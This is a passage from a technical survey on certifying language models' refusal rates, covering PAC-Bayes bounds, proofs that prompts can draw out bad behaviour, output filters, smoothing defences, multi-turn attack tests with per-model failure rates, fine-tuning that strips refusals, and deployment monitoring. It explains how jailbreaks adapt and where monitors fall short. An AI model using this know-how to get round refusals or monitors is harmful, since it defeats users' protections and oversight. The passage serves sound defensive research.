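| Every prompt works 0.1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 0.1% |
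| 1% of prompts work 10% of the time | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% of prompts work every time | 63% | 0.1% | 100% |

All three models could have the same certificate, because it limits only the average. Attempts with different random prompts are independent for every model, so the first column is the same in every row, but attempts with the same prompt are independent only in the top row. In the bottom row, most people who repeat one prompt never succeed, but anyone who finds a working prompt can reuse it and share it. Real models probably lie in between, since many of the jailbreak prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested worked on some attempts and failed on others.

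People who keep trying also learn from the replies. Suppose a prompt works only if ten separate wording choices are all right, and each choice has two options. A random prompt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working, again about 0.1%. But if each reply shows whether the last change helped, someone can settle the choices one at a time and succeed within about a dozen attempts. The calculation for independent attempts badly underestimates this person's chances.

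### Certifying repeated attempts

A developer can include repetition in the certificate by changing the loss. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, did this for images with added noise. For refusals, their three measures of risk would be:

- the *averaged risk*, the probability that one random rewording of a random request works
- the *averaged-max risk*, the probability that at least one of *m* random rewordings works
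- the *worst-case risk*, the probability that any permitted rewording works.

The averaged risk is at most as large as the averaged-max risk, which is at most as large as the worst-case risk and rises towards it as *m* grows. Viallard and colleagues prove PAC-Bayes bounds for the first two.

A held-out test can use the same idea. Suppose a developer draws 300 new requests, generates 1,000 random rewordings of each, and finds that the model refuses all 300,000 prompts. If we count each request as one data point, we can say with 95% confidence that at least one of 1,000 such rewordings would get past the model for at most 1% of new requests. Sending 300,000 different requests once each would give about the same limit for 1,000 attempts, but the developer would have to find 1,000 times as many requests.

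This limit still depends on the program that generates the rewordings. Viallard and colleagues show that the worst-case risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the attacker's chosen inputs and the random ones. For a skilled attacker this distance could be close to 1, and the inequality would then give no useful limit.

### Can some prompt always draw out harmful behaviour?

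Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training cannot protect a model against every prompt if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

where *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights. If the text is more typical of *P*₋ than of *P*₊, the model's continuation will come more from *P*₋.

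Suppose each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by *e*^β on average. After *s* sentences, the odds are about α*e*^(β*s*), so the ill-behaved component takes over once *s* exceeds ln(1/α)/β. Their theorem guarantees a prompt of

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as *P*₋, where ε is the permitted difference on a scale from −1 to +1.

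The result is worrying because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as a component's weight shrinks. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, a component with a weight of one in a million needs a prompt of about four sentences, and one with a weight of one in a trillion needs only about seven. Other precautions also lengthen the required prompt but don't make the attack impossible. A protective system prompt adds sentences in proportion to its own length, and choosing the best-behaved of 100 responses adds about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own refusals strengthen the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more.

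Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they fine-tuned a separate copy to behave badly and used text from that copy as prompts. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the prediction. But the test measured traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not whether the model would give dangerous instructions.

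The theorem requires the ill-behaved component to remain ill-behaved after every prompt, and each new sentence to keep separating it from the well-behaved one. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough. If a model wrote a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, a component that wrote only harmful sentences would have a weight of 10^(−6*s*) over *s* sentences, so no fixed α would work. The theorem would not apply, and longer prompts would not help an attacker. The assumption is plausible for real models because they adapt to context, but nobody can directly measure α and β in a deployed model.

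The certified non-refusal rate can be very low even if the result holds, because the constructed prompts may have almost no probability under the certified distribution. The result also covers only a fixed model that users influence through text, not a system that changes the model's internal activations or checks its output. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, also provide protection.

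### A PAC-Bayes bound that points the other way

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a PAC-Bayes bound to argue that pretraining teaches models harmful content. They split each prompt into a *concept*, which is its subject, and a *query*, which is the wording around it. In "Tell me how to bake a cake", the concept is baking a cake and "Tell me how to" is the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, while the query affects how likely each one is. A jailbreak changes the query and keeps the harmful concept.

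Their loss is the total variation distance between the model's responses and those in the world that produced the training text. If harmful concepts make up a share *a* of the pretraining prompts, then with high probability

average loss on harmful prompts ≤ (training loss + √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) )) / *a*.

A low bound is desirable in a refusal certificate, where compliance counts as an error. Here, though, the error is a failure to imitate the training text, including its harmful parts, so a low bound guarantees that the model has learned to produce harmful responses.

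Suppose the training loss is 0.02, the square-root term is 0.01 and a tenth of the prompts are harmful. The average loss on harmful prompts is then at most 0.3. If the training text answers such prompts harmfully 95% of the time, the pretrained model must do so at least 65% of the time. If only 1% of the prompts are harmful, the bound is 3, which is vacuous. Su and colleagues base their claim of a non-vacuous bound on a theoretical estimate that assumes pretraining prompts greatly outnumber parameters. Nobody can measure their loss directly, because it requires the true distribution of responses to each prompt.

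This theorem covers the model before safety training. For the model afterwards, Su and colleagues assume that harmful responses remain possible and that an attacker can move the model's response probabilities a distance ε towards harm by changing the query. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful responses reaches a small threshold. They prove that the attacker succeeds with probability at least

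1 − γ × (1 − Φ(*z*))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The value of *z* grows with ε and with the number of possible harmful responses compared with safe ones. The factor γ measures how strongly safety training has concentrated the possible models in the region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with a uniform spread.

The conclusion depends heavily on γ. If *z* is 3, then 1 − Φ(*z*) is 0.00135. With γ = 100, the attacker succeeds at least 86% of the time, but with γ = 1,000 the lower limit is negative and therefore uninformative. Safety training is meant to produce a high γ. For a single deployed model, γ is infinite if the model is beyond the attacker's reach. If the model is within reach, the jailbreak follows from the assumption about what the attacker can do. The theorem therefore explains why jailbreaks are likely when safety training is shallow, but it does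 not prove that every safety-trained model has one.

Su and colleagues also propose a change to preference training. The usual method keeps the new model close to the old one, including on harmful prompts, where the old model may respond badly. Their method instead compares the new model with the old model's response to a safer version of the prompt. On HarmBench, this reduced the average attack success rate from 42% to 37%.

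### Does filtering the output escape these arguments?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the pessimistic argument to models with external filters. They consider safety training that makes harmful responses less likely but never impossible, followed by a filter with limited computing power. They argue that such a filter may miss some harm, partly because harmful and harmless text can be computationally hard to tell apart. In their experiments, the measured harm rate fell as filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero.

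The experiments are weak evidence that the rate of harmful responses has a permanent minimum above zero, because they used keywords to classify responses as harmful, and false positives alone could keep the measured rate above zero. A rate above zero is also a very weak condition, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, including texts that nobody would see in the lifetime of the service.

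A filter can in fact guarantee a very low probability for a given response, whatever the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for models that should stay on one subject. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that learns only from text on the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes a response *y* to the prompt *x*, and the system releases it only if

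*L(y|x)* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G(y)*

where *L* and *G* are the probabilities that the main model and the guide give to the response, *N* is its length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the check is. After *T* rejected proposals, the system declines to answer.

In any one round, the system can release *y* only if *L(y|x)* is below 2^(*kN*) × *G(y)*. Over *T* rounds, the probability of releasing *y* is therefore at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G(y)*. The prompt does not appear in this limit, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

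Such a guarantee, unlike an average certificate, also covers someone who adapts each attempt to all the earlier replies. If the probability of a particular response is at most one in 100,000 whatever the prompt, then 1,000 attempts produce it with probability at most 1%.

In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues limited the probability of producing each response in a set of off-topic examples to at most one in 100,000, but their system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic ones. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. Tightening the limit to one in ten billion reduced the score to 47.7%.

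However, each limit applies to one exact wording. If a harmful answer has 100,000 possible wordings, each with a probability of at most one in 100,000, the limits add up to 100%. Emde and colleagues do not calculate this sum because the set of forbidden responses is too large to list. A certificate for their sample of off-topic responses also does not cover all the others.

VALID also restricts outputs by subject rather than by harm. The guide model cannot detect when an acceptable sentence is a bad answer to a particular question, and it may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. A chemistry assistant needs a guide model trained on chemistry, which could also give a high probability to dangerous chemistry. A general chat model is allowed to discuss almost every subject, so VALID would provide little protection.

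### Guarantees against small changes

Researchers working on image classifiers have combined a worst-case guarantee with a PAC-Bayes bound. They start with *randomised smoothing*, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed for Gaussian noise. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change to the original image below a certain size can alter it.

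For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the leading answer wins 90% of the time. The guarantee then covers every change with a Euclidean length up to 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, extend this guarantee to new images. They count an error whenever the smoothed classifier is wrong or its margin is too small, then apply the usual PAC-Bayes theorem. This bounds the share of new images on which some permitted change could cause a mistake. For randomised networks with about 4.8 million and 41 million parameters, they obtained non-vacuous bounds only slightly above the certified error on test images.

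A guarantee of this form would be very useful for refusals. It would mean that, for all but 1% of new requests, no permitted rewording would make the model comply. But it is hard to define which rewordings to permit. Small changes to an image usually leave its content the same, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a jailbreak may replace every word while keeping the same request.

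SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) applies smoothing to text by randomly changing some characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original certificate assumes that an attack string always fails once at least *k* of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) showed that this assumption is false for two 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks worked less often as more characters changed, but their success rate levelled off above zero.

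Their replacement assumes only that, after at least *k* changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. In one example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. With *k* = 6 and ε = 0.05, the attack fails on each altered copy with probability at least about 93%, and the vote makes the attack even less likely to succeed.

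The value of ε comes from experiments with known attacks, so the certificate depends on new attack strings being as fragile as the old ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes. Attacks in ordinary language survived more changes than strings of odd characters did. In their example, an organisation wants a 95% chance of stopping each attack. If the defence only just meets that target, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of 14 independent attacks succeeds.

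### Checking part of a guardrail

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided having to measure distance between texts by working inside a guardrail classifier. The classifier's last step turns a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, into a score for harm. They drew boxes around the hidden states of known toxic prompts and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would flag every point in the box.

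They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every box contained points that the classifier would miss. Some boxes were bound to fail, because the toxic prompts used to draw them included some that the classifier already missed, with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the hidden states and calculated that 90% of the distribution lay above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

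These percentages describe the fitted distributions, not the share of new toxic prompts that the classifier would catch. A box that passed would still cover only prompts whose hidden states fall inside it. For Llama, a single box contained 23% of the held-out toxic prompts. The method does not examine how the rest of the network turns text into a hidden state, so an attacker could look for harmful prompts that land outside the box.

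### Treating the attacker as part of the sample

A developer can also certify a model against a particular strategy of repeated attempts by counting each complete run of the strategy as one data point. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for conversations with several turns in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*

For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, the researchers wrote 100 related but milder questions and linked those with similar meanings. A program then generated conversations by moving from question to question. The adaptive version tended to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged any response in it catastrophic. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate.

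The table gives the median lower and upper limits for the adaptive strategy.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

A low limit for one strategy is poor evidence about another, because the strategy can matter as much as the model. When the program chose cybercrime questions at random and sometimes added a known jailbreak, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was only 2.8–20.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, the same random strategy was more successful than the adaptive one, with an interval of 72.1–93.5%.

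The intervals are also wide and do not account for the judge's mistakes. Even if none of the 50 conversations produces a catastrophic response, the upper limit is 7.1%. At that rate, someone who ran ten independent conversations with the same strategy would have a 52% chance of getting at least one catastrophic response.

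## What would keep a certificate valid once the model is in use?

A certificate stays valid only while the model, its settings and the mix of harmful prompts stay as they were when the developer computed it. In a chat service all of these change, sometimes without anyone deciding to change them. After some changes the developer can rerun the old prompts, but other changes require new prompts.

| Change | Why the old limit no longer applies | What would restore a limit |
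|---|---|---|
| New weights | The count of compliances belongs to the old model | Rerun the old prompts and add any bits the update needs |
| New system prompt or decoding settings | The same prompts may get different responses | Rerun the old prompts |
| New tools | Responses also depend on what the tools return | Rerun the old prompts with the tools, if the tools behave stably |
| New mix of harmful prompts | The old sample comes from the wrong distribution | Collect new prompts |

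A rerun takes little computing time, but someone has to judge the responses again.

Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to models that take several turns and call tools. A tool that always gives the same answer to the same call adds no randomness, so the theorem applies unchanged. If a tool's answers are random, the proof can treat that randomness as numbers drawn in advance, as it does with the model's own sampling. But the theorem does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time. A chat model with web search could respond differently to the same prompt next month because the web has changed, even if the developer has changed nothing.

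### Fine-tuning after certification

Further fine-tuning can quickly undo refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on only ten harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% to 33% of the harmful prompts in three benchmarks. With a defence that protects the internal features linked to refusal, the same models refused 97% to 99%. Complying with 3% of harmful prompts would still far exceed the 0.7% limit in the running example.

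Earlier work that Asif and Amiri cite found that harmless training data can also weaken refusals, so a customer may void a certificate without meaning to. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, and the certificate covers only unmodified copies.

Fine-tuning a certified model need not loosen its PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes, with the settings and random seed fixed beforehand and the notes chosen without regard to the certification prompts. Anyone with the base model, the notes and the original 80-bit file could then rebuild the new model by repeating the fine-tuning. Because the notes do not depend on the certification prompts, they can count as part of the decoder, so the description length stays at 80 bits however many weights the hospital changes.

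The developer would still have to rerun the 10,000 prompts. If the new model refused all of them, its limit would be 0.7% again. If it complied with 70%, roughly as in the ten-example experiments, its limit would be about 75%. This argument follows from the theorem but is not a published result. A developer could reuse a held-out sample in the same way.

### Certifying again on real prompts

When the mix of prompts changes, the developer can compute a new limit from a sample of the new mix. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues for this case, mentioned earlier, applies to a model that the developer fixed before drawing the new sample. With probability at least 1−δ,

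true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*a*) √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

where *n* is the number of new tasks and *a* the number of responses to each. The description-length terms in their main formula came from dividing the permitted error among all the adaptors that training might have produced. The new sample played no part in choosing the adaptor, so the one finished model gets the whole allowance, and only ordinary sampling error remains.

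For the programming adaptor, the description-length terms come to about 2,391 nats, while ln(2/δ) is only 3.7. So about 780 new tasks would give the same penalty, 5.5 percentage points, as the 504,885 training tasks did.

Zhu and colleagues also tested each of their four specialised models on the other three domains. All twelve guarantees were non-vacuous, and nine were higher than the base model's accuracy. The mathematics model's guarantee for general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database-query model's guarantee for mathematics was 4 points below it. No one could have predicted this difference from the original certificates.

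With a sample of real harmful prompts, the developer can certify the model without PAC-Bayes. If the model refuses all 3,000 held-out prompts, the upper limit on its rate of failing to refuse is 0.1%. PAC-Bayes is relevant only if the developer also wants to train on those prompts. An 80-bit adaptor trained and certified on all 3,000 would have a limit of 2.3% at best, whereas training on half and testing on the other half could give 0.2%.

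### Finding the harmful prompts

Screening chat logs, as described earlier, takes much more work when harmful requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, finding 3,000 means screening about 30 million conversations. Testing a random sample of all conversations does not solve this problem. If 3,000 random conversations contain no harmful response, then at most 0.1% of all conversations do. But only 0.01% contain a harmful request, so the model could be complying with every one.

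Even with an accurate judge, people would have to check the flagged conversations, because otherwise harmless requests that the model rightly answered would count as failures. If the judge flags 1% of harmless conversations, then out of 30 million conversations it would flag about 300,000 harmless ones and at most 3,000 with harmful requests. Reading them at a minute each would take about 5,000 hours, and most of what the readers saw would be private conversations that contained nothing harmful.

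The requests that the judge misses can also distort the measured non-refusal rate. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are disguised, and the judge flags 95% of the plain requests but only 20% of the disguised ones. Disguised requests then make up 2.3% of the sample. If the model refuses every plain request but complies with 20% of the disguised ones, its true non-refusal rate is 2%, while the rate in the sample is about 0.5%. Collecting more prompts in the same way would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't correct this bias.

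The developer could have people read random conversations that the judge did not flag, to look for harmful requests it missed. In this example the judge misses one harmful request in eight, so people would have to read about 80,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed request.

### Watching for a rise in failures

A certificate based on real prompts describes the period in which the developer collected them. The developer has to keep testing to find out whether the certified limit still holds, but an ordinary confidence limit does not account for repeated checks. A 95% limit computed once has at most a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. A developer who recomputes it every day and reacts to the first bad result will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

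*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with time-uniform bounds. Before release, the developer computes an upper limit on the model's error rate on the original distribution. During use, the developer keeps updating a lower limit on the average error rate since release. An alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The developer can also compare the lower limit with a fixed threshold, such as a non-refusal rate of 1%.

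The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. The distribution may drift in any way, as long as the cases are independent and the loss is bounded. A shift that does not raise the error rate should not trigger an alarm. The method needs true labels for at least some cases, although they may arrive late.

A betting argument can give a guarantee that holds indefinitely. To test the claim that a model complies with at most 1% of harmful prompts, the developer starts with a stake of 1, triples it whenever the model complies, and multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, whenever the model refuses. If the claim is true throughout, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at 20 with 95% confidence, however often anyone checks the stake.

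The table gives approximate average delays for this test, with the number of conversations needed if one in 10,000 is harmful.

| True non-refusal rate | Harmful prompts before the alarm | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,700 | 17 million |
| 3% | 260 | 2.6 million |
| 10% | 40 | 400,000 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for harmful shifts in general, where a larger rise in the error rate means a shorter expected delay in detection.

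Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average failure rate since release, so a long good record can hide a later rise. Suppose a model complies with 0.1% of the first 10,000 harmful prompts, then a new jailbreak spreads and the rate rises to 5%. The average passes 1% only after another 2,250 harmful prompts, and the alarm comes later still. Starting a new test at every time point avoids this delay, but the developer then controls the average time to a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

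### Using fewer human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of monitoring to a language model and uses a second model, the judge, to supply most of the labels. Each step uses one answer with a true label and 15 without. The method takes the judge's estimate of the error rate on the unlabelled answers and corrects it by the difference between the true and judged error on the labelled answer. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is.

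In their experiment, a small model answered benchmark questions that became harder at step 200. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, about step 500 with the judge's help, and about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

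The saving was therefore modest, and it could be smaller for refusals because the correction depends on labelled examples in which the judge is wrong. If the judge misses one compliance in every 1,000 responses, people would have to label thousands of responses to find more than a few of these mistakes. Monitoring without any true labels requires assumptions about the model or judge that are hard to check. In a related image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the label-free method never raised an alarm.

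### What PAC-Bayes can add to monitoring

Anytime-valid PAC-Bayes bounds, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also study, hold at every sample size simultaneously, so they suit a developer who keeps collecting prompts and retraining. One way to obtain such a bound is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among the possible sample sizes, giving size *n* a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²), so that the shares add up to δ. This adds ln(π²*n*²/6) to the confidence term, or 18.9 nats for 10,000 prompts, and raises the limit for the 80-bit adaptor from 0.7% to 0.9%.

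This small increase lets the developer add prompts, retrain and recompute the limit as often as necessary. After each retraining, someone has to judge the new model's responses to all the accumulated prompts. The bound also assumes that every prompt comes from the same distribution, so it allows for a growing sample but does not detect a change in how people misuse the model.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to detect such changes. The researchers train a robot's controller and compute upper and lower limits on its average cost in the training environments. A failed grasp, for example, might have a cost of 1 and a successful one a cost of 0. They then record the costs in new environments. If these are too high to be consistent with the upper limit, the detector reports a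 harmful shift. If they are low enough compared with the lower limit, it reports that the new environments are no worse. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The method bounds the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a shift. In tests with a grasping arm and a drone, a handful of trials was often enough to detect a shift. A robot's sensors can measure how well each trial went, whereas someone has to judge whether a chat model's response complies with a harmful prompt. The test applies to one batch of trials, so a developer repeating it daily would need a correction for repeated testing or a time-uniform version.

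Nobody seems to have applied either PAC-Bayes method to a chat model's refusals, but a new calculation shows how the tightness of the certificate would affect such a detector. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 new harmful prompts and counts how many the model complies with. The developer raises an alarm if a count at least that high would have at most a 5% chance when the true non-refusal rate equals the certified limit. The alarm would require 13 compliances under a limit of 0.7%, 47 under the 3.6% limit of a 500-bit adaptor, and only 7 under a held-out limit of 0.3%. If the true rate rose from 0.1% to 3%, the model would comply with about 30 of the prompts, which would set off the alarm under the 0.7% and 0.3% limits but not under the 3.6% limit.
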